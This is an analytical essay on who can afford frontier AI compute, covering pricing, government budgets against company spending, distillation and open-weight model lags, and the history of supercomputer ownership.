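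Some of this has already happened by default. Heim noted that ChatGPT's automatic mode decides whether a question needs a powerful model, and that Anthropic had begun giving users the smaller Claude Sonnet unless they chose otherwise.

Market figures fit the same account. Kress told analysts that token prices had fallen by almost 60% since May. Over the same period, B200 rents rose by 28%. For an operator's income per chip to keep pace with the rent, each chip would have to produce about 3.2 times as many tokens. Newer hardware and better software could provide some of that increase, and lighter models the rest. Operators may also have accepted lower margins.

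EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price paid per token fell by 39% in one month, so spending rose by only 8%. EconoTimes attributes the drop in price to competition, and Anthropic and OpenAI did cut their prices in November. But the average also falls when customers shift work to cheaper models, even if the best model's price stays the same.

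### Could governments outbid companies?

Suppose developers auction 1,000 chip-hours. A drug company will pay up to $50 an hour for 200 of them, a ministry up to $40 for 100, and a software company up to $30 for 600. Office workers will pay $5 an hour for as many as they can get. The three large buyers take 900 hours, and the office workers get the last 100 at $5 an hour.

If the software company's needs then double to 1,200 hours, it bids for all the hours the other two leave, the price rises to $30, and the office workers drop out. The ministry still gets its 100 hours, but it is one of three customers. To be the only customer, it would have to want all 1,000 hours and pay more than $50 for each.

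Governments own much less AI computing power than companies do. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers built since 2019. Companies' share of their total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The largest government machine, El Capitan at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had 22% of the performance of Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI. The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity and may omit secret government machines as well as many corporate ones.

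Colossus had 200,000 chips of roughly H100 class at the time, so El Capitan was equivalent to about 44,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic to more than a million, with around 16 million in operation worldwide. In October 2025, the US Department of Energy announced a much larger public machine, Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell chips. That is perhaps 250,000 H100-equivalents, or 15% of what OpenAI had. Nvidia and Oracle were to build Solstice in a partnership that includes industry investment and use.

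A state that owns few computers may not be at a disadvantage if it can rent them. The next table compares what companies spend on AI with the money available to governments. The military totals come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and cover all military spending, including soldiers and ships.

| Who pays | For what | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Companies worldwide | AI chips and data centres, yearly rate in 2026 | nearly $1 trillion |
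| OpenAI | Computing, 2026 | $50 billion |
| Anthropic | Computing, third quarter of 2026 | $9.86 billion |
| United States | All military spending, 2024 | $997 billion |
| China | All military spending, 2024 (estimate) | $314 billion |
| Britain | All military spending, 2024 | $82 billion |
| European Union | Fund for AI "gigafactories", announced in 2025 | €20 billion |
| US Defense Department | Ceiling of four AI contracts, July 2025 | $800 million |

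The United States could afford to displace the customers of one leading developer. Anthropic's third-quarter figures imply revenue of about $17 billion for the quarter, or $68 billion a year. Matching that would take 7% of the American military budget, but more than four fifths of Britain's. China could also afford it, but American law and the developers' own policies are obstacles. Almost no other government could, though Gulf states with large sovereign wealth funds might, since they can invest without waiting for a yearly budget.

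Taking over the chips would be far harder. Renting all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that existed at the end of 2025 for a year would cost about $300 billion at late-November rents, close to China's entire military budget. Those chips provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and the stock has kept growing. NVIDIA took in $107.6 billion from data centres in a single quarter of 2026. A government that tried to rent everything would also drive up rents.

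Governments have agreed to spend much less on using AI than AI companies spend on computing power. In July 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. At $9.52 an hour per chip, $200 million rents about 2,400 B200 chips for a year. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to lease xAI's first Colossus data centre and part of its second. Later or classified government contracts may be much larger, but they would have to be many times the size of the 2025 contracts to match that lease.

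Civilian agencies have paid even less. In August 2025, OpenAI offered American federal agencies a year of its business version of ChatGPT for $1 per agency, and Anthropic soon matched the price. Developers gave up income to win government users rather than selling scarce tokens to the highest bidder. A war or an arms race could, within months, change how much a rich state is willing to spend. Even then, its agencies would need enough secure data centres and suitable work to use the chips.

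States that can't outbid others for computing power may be able to bargain with energy. Leicht suggests that American allies offer developers and cloud companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. If the companies broke the agreement, they would be left with an expensive data centre and no power to run it. Such a deal could help a middle-sized country keep access for both its ministries and its companies during a shortage.

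### The developers' own claim

Any outside bidder also competes with the company that made the model. Developers own or lease the chips, pay the serving cost without a profit margin, and can use a new model before anyone else knows about it. Heim cited reports that research and development take about 60% of the computing at these companies. If that is right, all paying customers, public and private, share the remaining 40%.

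A developer's cost of using its own AI system depends on whether customers are waiting. Suppose that serving a batch of tokens costs $20 and customers pay $40 for it. If chips are idle, a researcher's experiment using that batch needs to be worth only $20. If customers are waiting, the experiment displaces a sale, so it needs to be worth more than $40. A ministry that offered $60 would get the tokens unless the developer thought its own research was worth more.

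A company could earn $8.3 billion a year by renting out every 100,000 B200 chips it keeps for its own research, at the late-November rate. A developer would give that up only for something very valuable, such as a better training method that improves all its later models. OpenAI's heavy internal use of coding agents suggests that it highly values at least some of this work. The more research the models can do by themselves, the more a developer may prefer to use them itself rather than sell access to them.

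But developers need customers to pay for the chips. Anthropic's computing commitments far exceed the money it has raised from investors, and if it stopped selling its best model, some of its customers would go to OpenAI or Google. Developers owned by richer companies have more freedom, but they compete for chips with their parent company's other businesses. Google assigns about half of its AI computing to its cloud business, and its research laboratory, DeepMind, shares the other half with search and advertising. According to outside estimates from mid-2025, Meta divided its chips evenly between frontier AI and choosing what to show people on Facebook and Instagram.

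The leading developers could also take a larger share of the world's computing power from other companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. If two companies with a combined 20% share quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40% within two and a half years and about 80% within five. Smaller laboratories and other kinds of AI would lose chips long before the leaders had to turn away their most profitable customers.

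After that, developers could expand only as fast as the industry built chips and data centres. For developers to keep quadrupling their computing power, the world would have to more than double its spending on both every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI makes the whole economy grow dramatically faster. Private buyers would then also have more money to spend on inference. If developers instead kept their best models for themselves, they would have a private monopoly on them, which would affect the balance of power between companies and states.

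A government that was outbid for chips could still get them by law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the American president require companies to accept certain government orders and fill them first. Congress could also favour private buyers at home. Leicht mentions the GAIN Act, a proposal to give Americans first refusal on American chips, and imagines a similar rule for tokens. Either measure would be a policy decision, even if a shortage prompted it.

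## How soon do cheaper models catch up?

A buyer who can't afford the newest model, or can't get enough chips to run it, can wait for a cheaper model that does the same work. The catch-up time is the delay between when a capability first appears and when a given buyer can afford it. It depends on how soon developers reproduce the capability in a cheaper model and how much further the price then has to fall.

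### How distillation works

One of the quickest ways to make a cheaper model is distillation, in which a strong model, the teacher, supplies training material for another, the student. The developer collects a large set of problems and has the teacher answer them, usually with its reasoning written out. The developer then filters out bad answers, for instance by running the teacher's code or checking its final numbers, and trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time. In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores each token, so the training corrects the student's own mistakes.

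The teacher's owner can train a student better than an outsider can. Suppose the teacher gives the next word a 60% chance of being "so", a 30% chance of being "therefore" and a 10% chance of being "but". The owner can train the student to match all three numbers, while a customer usually sees only the word that came up and needs many answers to estimate them. Companies that sell closed models also hide the models' full reasoning by default, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out.

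Distillation makes a student model cheaper to train, which helps its developer. Buyers care more about the cost of running the student, which is lower only if the student is smaller than the teacher model or uses fewer tokens.

Skill at problems with checkable answers transfers well from large models to smaller ones. In its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 school mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1, which has 671 billion weights. When DeepSeek instead trained the same original model with reinforcement learning, it solved only 47%.

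Skill at long, open-ended work seems to carry over less well to cheaper models. Amazon (2026) compared 13 models when it launched its own open-weight model, Ergo. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, slightly above Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2. On Amazon's private set of very long tasks, Kimi scored 13.1 and Fable 72.6. American agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling American models, and Kimi's much weaker result on the private tasks fits Epoch AI's observation that distilled models tend to look better on benchmarks than they are. But Kimi may also fall short on long tasks because Moonshot had less computing power for training, and the scores aren't enough to tell the two causes apart.

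### Copying a rival's model

A developer can distil its own model into a cheaper one without anyone's permission, and risks losing only some sales of the larger model. A rival has to obtain the larger model's answers as a customer, and OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using those answers to train competing models.

In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, sending requests through a grey market of proxies and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to the scale, the evasion and the breach of the sellers'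 terms.

Ten billion output tokens cost $400,000 at Fable 5.2's list price, while developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Price alone therefore does little to stop a rival from distilling a model on general sale, though blocking the rival's accounts may do more.

Sources disagree about how much the Chinese companies owe to distillation. The agencies call it the core of the companies' development strategy and say it significantly reduces their development time and spending. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, sees it as part of the much wider use of synthetic data, meaning training text that models write. Producing this data is now much of the daily work of improving any model, by his account. A good model also needs a suitable architecture, some data that only people can supply, and reinforcement learning, so on this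 view a company could not build one merely by copying another model's answers.

The teacher model no longer has to be American, either. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that developers don't need access to Claude or GPT now that there are strong open-weight models, which may also be easier to distil because developers can modify them. Sequoia Capital, an investor, gives an example in *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. The American company Thinking Machines did the first stage of training for its model Inkling independently, then used text from Kimi K2.5 to start the next stage. This was legal, whereas using Claude's text in the same way would have broken Anthropic's terms. If Kimi had learned from Claude, some of Claude's abilities may have reached Inkling anyway.

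### How far behind are open-weight models?

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. It measures this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had found a gap of three months and about 7 points.

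Other researchers have asked the same question with different tests. *How far behind are open models* (2026), by the team that runs WeirdML, a private test of machine-learning skills, examined 17 benchmarks. For each one, the team set a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and recorded when a closed model first reached each score and how many months later an open one did. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used METR's data on the length of software tasks that models can complete.

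The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied cybersecurity, as has Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test that uses photographs of furniture assembly. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka published another comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), on 3 December, using an index from Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale.

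| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models | When |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Epoch AI) | 3 months | October 2025 |
| General index (Epoch AI) | 4 months | January to May 2026 |
| Public benchmarks (WeirdML team) | 4 to 6 months | 2026 |
| Private benchmarks (WeirdML team) | 8 to 10 months | 2026 |
| Length of software tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 months | September 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | mid-2026 |
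| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6 to 7 months | November 2026 |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | 7 months | September 2026 |
| General index (Raschka) | 3 months | December 2026 |

Estimates of the lag differ most between public and private benchmarks. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and the WeirdML team suspects that developers of open models do this more. The team thinks the lag on real work is probably even longer, because the big closed laboratories have more business customers and learn from how those customers use their models. But testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. This could make the lag on private benchmarks look longer than it is.

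Studies also disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The WeirdML team found that it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also describes it widening slightly between October and May. In cybersecurity, however, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap there has narrowed.

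The lag measured on a single date can mislead, because it grows by a day every day until the next open release. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind, the age of Claude Fable 5.1, whose score it matched. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days. All these figures measure how long ago a closed model first did what an open one can do now. They don't predict when an open model will match Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on Raschka's index against Kimi's 337.

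A lag of a few months now matters less to buyers than it once did. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that DeepSeek R1 caused a sensation but nobody did economically valuable work with it. They judge that the open models of summer 2026, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion a year in revenue. A private buyer who had to give up the best closed models would therefore still have useful open models.

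### Two cheaper alternatives

Developers of closed models also undercut their own best models on price. In July, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, relayed Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 matched Fable 5 in many domains at the Opus line's lower prices. Mozilla reported that an open model came within two points of Fable 5 at 30% of Fable 5's list price.

The next versions of Anthropic's models were also close. Across the 12 tests of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in Amazon's comparison, Fable scored higher on six, Opus on five, and they tied on one. Anthropic could have achieved this by distilling its larger model, by training the smaller one longer, or both. Either way, customers can buy most of the flagship's abilities in a cheaper product.

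Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, is much cheaper but weaker. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that Ergo completed coding tasks at a tenth of Opus 5.5's cost and about 3.5 times as fast. Each Ergo attempt cost $1.41, which implies about $14 for Opus.

| Test | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public programming tasks | 74.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
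| Amazon's private programming tasks | 65.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Amazon's private very long tasks | 20.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 |
| Terminal-Bench Science, public | 21.3 | 61.2 | 70.2 |

Ergo passed 65.4% of its attempts at Amazon's private programming tasks, and Opus passed 85.3%. If a buyer can keep trying until an attempt passes, a passing result costs $2.16 with Ergo and about $16.50 with Opus. Opus is then just under eight times as expensive per passing result, compared with ten times per attempt.

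The cost of checking the work can remove the rest of Ergo's price advantage. If an engineer paid $120 an hour spends 20 minutes checking each attempt, that adds $40 per attempt, and a good result costs about $63 with either model. If checks take longer, Opus is cheaper because it needs fewer attempts. Ergo's low price therefore helps most where software can check the results automatically.

Retrying may not help on the very long tasks, because Ergo might fail the same ones every time. The tasks came from Amazon's businesses and Amazon ran most of the tests, so other buyers may see different results. Still, Ergo does much worse than the closed models on long tasks in Amazon's published figures, and Amazon had no reason to exaggerate that gap.

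### How long a buyer has to wait

The waiting time calculated earlier for o3 follows from the way a steady price fall compounds. If a capability costs k times what a buyer can pay and its price falls r-fold a year, it costs k / r^t times that amount after t years. The buyer can afford it once r^t equals k, so the wait in years is

t = ln k / ln r.

Earlier estimates put r at roughly five to ten. The table also includes a slower rate of three, because the rate is much less certain for agents that do long software tasks than for exam questions.

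| Starting price, as a multiple of what the buyer can pay | Wait at r = 3 | Wait at r = 5 | Wait at r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1 year |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 8.4 years | 5.7 years | 4 years |

Each tenfold increase in the starting price adds the same amount of time before a buyer with a smaller budget can afford the capability, so even an enormous budget gives only a limited head start. If prices fall tenfold a year, a ministry that can pay 100 times as much as a company gets a capability at most two years earlier. To be the only buyer for five years, governments would have to be willing to pay 100,000 times as much as the highest private bidder, or more than 3,000 times as much if prices fell fivefold a year.

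The formula assumes that the price falls smoothly and never stops falling. In practice, a price may hardly change for months and then drop when a new model arrives. It may also stop falling before the buyer can afford it, in which case the wait never ends. A growing budget shortens the wait, because r is then multiplied by the budget's yearly growth factor.

A buyer may eventually be able to afford every capability but never have the newest one. Suppose a new capability arrives at the start of each year, priced at 100 times what a law firm can pay, and its price then falls tenfold a year. The firm gets the 2027 capability in 2029 and the 2028 capability in 2030. By 2035, it can do far more than anyone could in 2027, but it is still two years behind.

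The delay grows if each new capability starts at a higher price than the last. If the starting price triples every year while the firm's budget stays the same, each wait is almost six months longer than the one before. The firm can still afford the 2027 capability at the start of 2029, but it can't afford the 2028 capability until mid-2030 or the 2029 capability until the end of 2031. It would fall further behind even though every existing capability was getting cheaper at the same rapid rate.

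### Why the biggest investors stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the same pattern among developers. It defines compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for a given investment in training. Better chips and algorithms raise it. For example, training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

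Higher efficiency lowers the investment needed to reach a given performance, so more developers can reach it (the "access effect"). It also raises the performance a given investment achieves, so the largest investors can reach higher performance than before too (the "performance effect").

Suppose, for illustration, that performance rises by one point whenever investment or efficiency goes up tenfold. A company that invests $1 billion is then two points ahead of one that invests $10 million. If efficiency rises tenfold, both gain a point. The smaller company can now do things it couldn't do before, but the larger one is still two points ahead. If the larger company also increases its investment faster than the smaller one, as leading developers have done, the gap widens.

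Pilz and colleagues add some exceptions. Many uses have a performance ceiling. For example, software for reading handwritten digits has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly improve on it, and everyone else catches up. Leaders can also let others skip the cost of training by selling access or publishing weights. But a leader that has built its model into products people already use may keep its customers after losing its technical advantage.

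Their model concerns training, but much of the argument also applies to inference. Cheaper inference lets a small firm run a task it couldn't afford before, but it also lets a rich company or ministry run the same task many more times or with far more reasoning. The faster the returns to extra inference diminish, the less the richer buyer gains.

Followers catch up faster than their smaller computing budgets would suggest. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, combined. Pilz and colleagues cite research in which the computing needed for image recognition halved every nine months and chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years. At those rates, efficiency rises about 3.6-fold a year, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would need about 1.8 years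 to catch up. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was only six or seven months behind in cybersecurity.

The comparison is rough, because language models may improve at a different rate and total spending covers more than one model's training. But it suggests that followers save a lot of time by other means. They can hire experienced people, read published research, distil stronger models, or copy an approach that has already worked for a leader.

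### When a few months matter

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz argue that governments and leading developers should prepare defences during the "critical period" before many others can reproduce a new capability. For example, a developer whose model is the first to find a certain kind of software flaw can help others repair such flaws before attackers have a similar model. Once an open-weight model has that capability, attackers can remove its safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes.

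For a bank or hospital, getting a new model before attackers do then matters more than how long cheaper models take to catch up on average. A three-month lead would give it time to make repairs, but it gets no lead if it has to wait for the same cheap version as attackers. A government that could pay from the first day might protect its own networks while private ones remained exposed.

A short lag also matters in what Pilz and colleagues call zero-sum competition, where a user gains only by doing better than an opponent. A trading firm can lose most of the profit to a rival with a slightly better model, and a law firm can lose a case to one. These buyers have reason to pay very high prices for the newest model, so governments are less likely to be the only customers.

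A lag of the same number of months also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Mozilla estimates that the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones can, based on a 4.4-month lag and a time horizon that doubles every 5.5 months. If the horizon doubled every 3.3 months, a rate found in the 2026 reply to Ord, the same lag would let closed models complete tasks 2.5 times as long.

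For routine work, using a model that trails the best ones does little harm, and some people prefer a weaker model. A programmer who commented on the WeirdML team's analysis had access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes used a small Qwen model because it needed close supervision, which kept the programmer familiar with the code.

### What would lengthen the wait

Stricter limits on distillation would probably slow some followers. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish Chinese capabilities that rest on China's own chips, talent and data from those that come from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They single out distillation because its effect may be large and it is comparatively easy to restrict.

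They also point out that we can't predict from the current lag what would happen if American developers slowed down. A follower that depends on copying would have less to copy, while one with strong research of its own would keep closing the gap.

Overly broad limits could also slow domestic competitors. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* (2026) reports that large technology companies published a letter in favour of open weights in the summer. They asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with the unlawful extraction of models. A rule that made every use of another model's output risky would affect companies such as Thinking Machines, and the remaining sellers would have less reason to cut prices.

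Chip controls work more slowly, because they limit the computing power Chinese developers have to train and serve new models but don't remove models people have already downloaded. That could lengthen the lag for everyone who relies on Chinese models, including buyers in the United States. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model on 3 December, Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Losing access to Chinese models would therefore have left American users of open-weight models about six months behind the frontier instead of about three.

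Developers could also stop publishing their models' weights. Epoch AI's data show that Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a paid online service, though it had published the weights of many earlier Qwen models. Lambert reported on Interconnects that Alibaba's Qwen team had since announced an open-weight release of its next large model, and that Xi Jinping had publicly committed China to openness as a strategy. According to Mozilla, policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open models over the summer and decided against it.

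Licence conditions can limit price competition even when a model's weights are published. Ergo's licence lets anyone run and modify the model without a fee, but a company with more than $20 million a year in revenue needs a separate agreement with Amazon before it can sell Ergo as a service. The Rundown AI notes that Amazon could gain customers who want it to host the model. If few large competitors can offer the same service, Amazon has less reason to cut its price to cost.

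Rivals might take longer to reproduce a model that only governments could afford, because they would have fewer of its answers to study. The catch-up lags of 2025 and 2026 come from a period when almost anyone could buy access to the leading models and learn from their answers. However, the developer could still distil the model into a version that companies would pay for.

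## What happened to supercomputers?

Frontier AI models have been on sale for only a few years, but governments and companies have been buying very expensive computers since the 1950s. A supercomputer is one of the fastest scientific computers of its day. Government bodies bought most of the early ones, so their later history is a useful test of whether a high price can restrict the best computing to governments.

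### The first buyers

Around 1960, two American nuclear weapons laboratories bought the fastest computers available. Livermore bought Univac's LARC, and Los Alamos bought IBM's Stretch. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes, bought a special version of Stretch called Harvest. The American government also helped fund the manufacturers. It paid for 35% of IBM's computing research and development in 1963, according to *Cold numbers* (2019), a study of superconducting computers.

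The Cray-1, which Seymour Cray's company first shipped in 1976, was more than ten times as fast as conventional computers. Los Alamos and Livermore both wanted the first one, and their rivalry delayed the purchase, according to EBSCO's *First Cray-1 Supercomputer Is Shipped to the Los Alamos National Laboratory*. The company settled the matter by giving Los Alamos a free trial. Its first official customer was the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), a federally funded laboratory in Colorado. NCAR's *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3* gives the 1977 price, including disks, as $8.86 million, or nearly $50 million in today's money.

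Cray Research sold 65 Cray-1s. *The marketplace of high-performance computing* (Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues, 1999) attributes the early American sales mainly to government laboratories and classified sites, but private buyers soon followed. The *Report of the Panel on Large Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (Lax, 1982) lists 42 American machines of this class, either installed or on order.

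| American owner | Machines | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons laboratories | 11 | Weapons research |
| Other federal or federally funded bodies | 15 | Fusion, reactors, intelligence, weather, aerodynamics and other work |
| Companies | 12 | Five for oil, three for renting out time, four for other work |
| Universities | 4 | Research |

Companies accounted for 29% of the machines within about six years of the first delivery. They bought supercomputers because calculation could replace expensive trial and error. Engineers used machines of this class to design the wings of the Boeing 767 and the Airbus A310, and one wing section had 40% less drag than those developed by earlier experimental methods. An oil company could recover the full price of a supercomputer by avoiding a few dry wells.

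Car makers came later, and software seems to have mattered as much as price. Strohmaier and colleagues trace Cray's success in the car and oil industries to the second half of the 1980s, when its machines had a standard operating system and software firms adapted their main programs for them. *Commercial Use of Supercomputers*, an analysis from 1994, found that every major car maker except Volvo owned a supercomputer. A rival, ETA, had a model with a higher peak speed than Cray's but neglected standard software, and its parent company closed it in 1989.

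### American universities go without

Universities had much more trouble getting access. The 1982 panel chaired by the mathematician Peter Lax, and sponsored by the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF), found that most American universities had no supercomputer. The NSF, which funds university research, had ended its university computing programme in 1972. At about the same time, IBM stopped giving universities generous discounts, under pressure from competitors and the Justice Department.

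Several foreign universities gave their researchers access to the CDC 7600, the most advanced scientific computer of the early 1970s, but no American campus had one. Time's *Matriculating at Supercomputer U* reported that Larry Smarr, an astrophysicist at the University of Illinois, had to use an American-made Cray-1 in West Germany. Many public bodies also had no supercomputer, including the National Bureau of Standards and most of the Defense Department's laboratories.

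Researchers could share a supercomputer, so the price of a whole machine wasn't the only obstacle. NCAR used its Cray-1 from about 1977 to 1983, according to *Cray-1 Machines*. The purchase price works out to about $170 for every hour of those six years, before electricity, maintenance and staff. Commercial bureaus also rented out supercomputer time, but academic and government researchers made little use of them. Lax attributes this to a lack of funds, the perceived high cost and poor networks. Some supercomputers were underused while leading scientists were asking for access.

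The way the government paid for research made the problem worse. A scientist who rented computer time from an individual grant had less left for salaries. Each researcher was therefore willing to pay little, even if a shared machine would have been worth its cost to all of them together.

NCAR had already shown how researchers could share supercomputers. It reserved 45% of its computing for university users, and more than 900 people from 80 institutions used its machines in a single year. A panel judged requests for more than five hours by their scientific merit and how efficiently they would use the machine. Researchers competed for a limited number of hours without having to outbid oil companies.

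In 1985, the NSF announced supercomputer centres at Princeton, Cornell, Illinois and the University of California at San Diego, and committed $200 million. The centres were to serve about 30 other universities over a network. NASA opened a newer machine, the Cray-2, to researchers across the country the following year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Gives Scientists Use of Supercomputer*. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Supercomputers* (1986), a paper for Congress, noted that federal programmes had expanded markedly over the previous two years.

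University scientists could not afford supercomputers at a time when weapons laboratories and oil companies were both buying them. The buyers had more money to spend on computing than the excluded institutions, some of which belonged to the government. The shortage eased when the government paid for the scientists' access.

### How cheap processors took over

In 1982, Lax's panel described the federal government as by far the largest customer for supercomputers and doubted that American manufacturers would develop much faster machines without public help. A new high-speed machine of conventional design cost about $150 million to develop. If it sold 65 copies, as the Cray-1 did, each buyer would have to contribute $2.3 million to cover development. A company that spent the same amount developing a desktop processor and sold a million would need only $150 from each buyer.

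Around 1990, these mass-market processors became fast enough to compete with specialised ones. By connecting hundreds of them and dividing each calculation among them, manufacturers could match a traditional supercomputer's speed at a lower price. Eugene Brooks, of the Livermore laboratory, called this "the attack of the killer micros". By the early 2000s, researchers were also building their own clusters from off-the-shelf parts. *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (2022) reports that most of the 500 fastest machines had specialised designs in 1993, but that at the time of writing 96% used Intel or AMD processors of the type found in ordinary PCs and servers.

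The TOP500 list, which began in June 1993, ranks the world's fastest known computers twice a year by how quickly they solve a large set of equations. The 1994 analysis counted 135 company machines, or 27% of the list. By June 1995, that share had fallen to 17%.

Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues explain in *High-Performance Computing in Industry* that government programmes had been paying for research sites to buy the new parallel machines. The new machines were often unreliable, so companies kept their older computers, which gradually became too slow for the list. From 1994, workstation makers sold more mature machines with several processors, and companies started buying again.

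| Date | Companies' share of machines | Companies' share of total performance |
|---|---|---|
| June 1995 | 17% | 8.7% |
| November 1996 | 29.6% | 14.8% |
| June 1999 | 48.2% | 24.0% |

Companies now had almost as many supercomputers as everyone else combined, though theirs were smaller than average. Much of the new demand came from businesses that wanted to run large databases, which had little to do with weapons or weather. The true number of company machines was probably higher, because the list left out machines built only for databases.

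In 1982, public buyers supported a supercomputer market that companies could also use. By 1999, commercial sales were paying for much of the technology in public machines. Strohmaier and colleagues concluded that by then, only manufacturers that also sold to businesses could afford to keep developing hardware for science.

### Who owns the fastest machines today

Public research centres still own seven of the ten fastest computers in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), from June. Microsoft owns one and the Italian oil company Eni owns two, though the Italian state holds about 30% of Eni. The fastest company-owned machine has 26% of the performance of the leader, LineShine, which is at a public centre in Shenzhen. TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten in November.

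Universities also have much better access to supercomputers than they did in 1982. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (Roth and Posner, 2026) counts 124 of the 500 machines as academic, including those at national centres that serve several universities.

The ranking is a poor guide to who has the most computing power for AI. *Green HPC* (2024) notes that the list now omits most of the machines owned by the largest cloud companies. The standard test also requires very precise arithmetic, which AI rarely needs. A SoftBank computer built from Nvidia's B200 chips ranks 21st on that test but seventh on one that allows less precise numbers.

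Companies own the largest known AI supercomputers, and their lead over public machines has been growing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year from 2019 to early 2025, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones.

*Retrospective on the Lax Report* finds that access to supercomputers has broadened since 1982, but warns that manufacturers design for this commercial demand, and their machines increasingly diverge from what scientists need. A state that can afford a very large machine may therefore still have difficulty buying the kind it wants.

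### How quickly the rest caught up

In June 1993, the fastest computer on the TOP500 list was about 150 times as fast as the 500th. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues calculate in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (2015) that performance grew 1.91-fold a year until 2008. At that rate, the last machine on the list would match the 1993 leader after about eight years. These figures measure performance, not price, and part of the growth came from owners buying machines with more processors.

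Progress then slowed. The speed needed to enter the list rose 16-fold between 2015 and June 2026, or about 29% a year. The fastest computer of 2015 would still have made the top 100 in June 2026. Only 27 machines were new to the list in November 2026, compared with an average of about 190 per edition before 2012. Missing entries from cloud companies may exaggerate the slowdown, but the old rate of catching up clearly didn't last.

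### When money was not enough

Some buyers could pay for a supercomputer but weren't allowed to buy one. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of fast computers to the Soviet bloc. In the late 1980s, India asked to buy a Cray X-MP for weather forecasting. American officials worried that it could also help design nuclear weapons, and they approved only a smaller model. India then began its own programme and had a parallel supercomputer, the PARAM 8000, by 1991.

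In 2015, the American government stopped Intel from supplying processors to upgrade China's Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer on the list. China has since relied more on its own designs, and LineShine uses custom processors and a custom network. Offering the manufacturers more money would not have helped either country, so cost did not exclude them.

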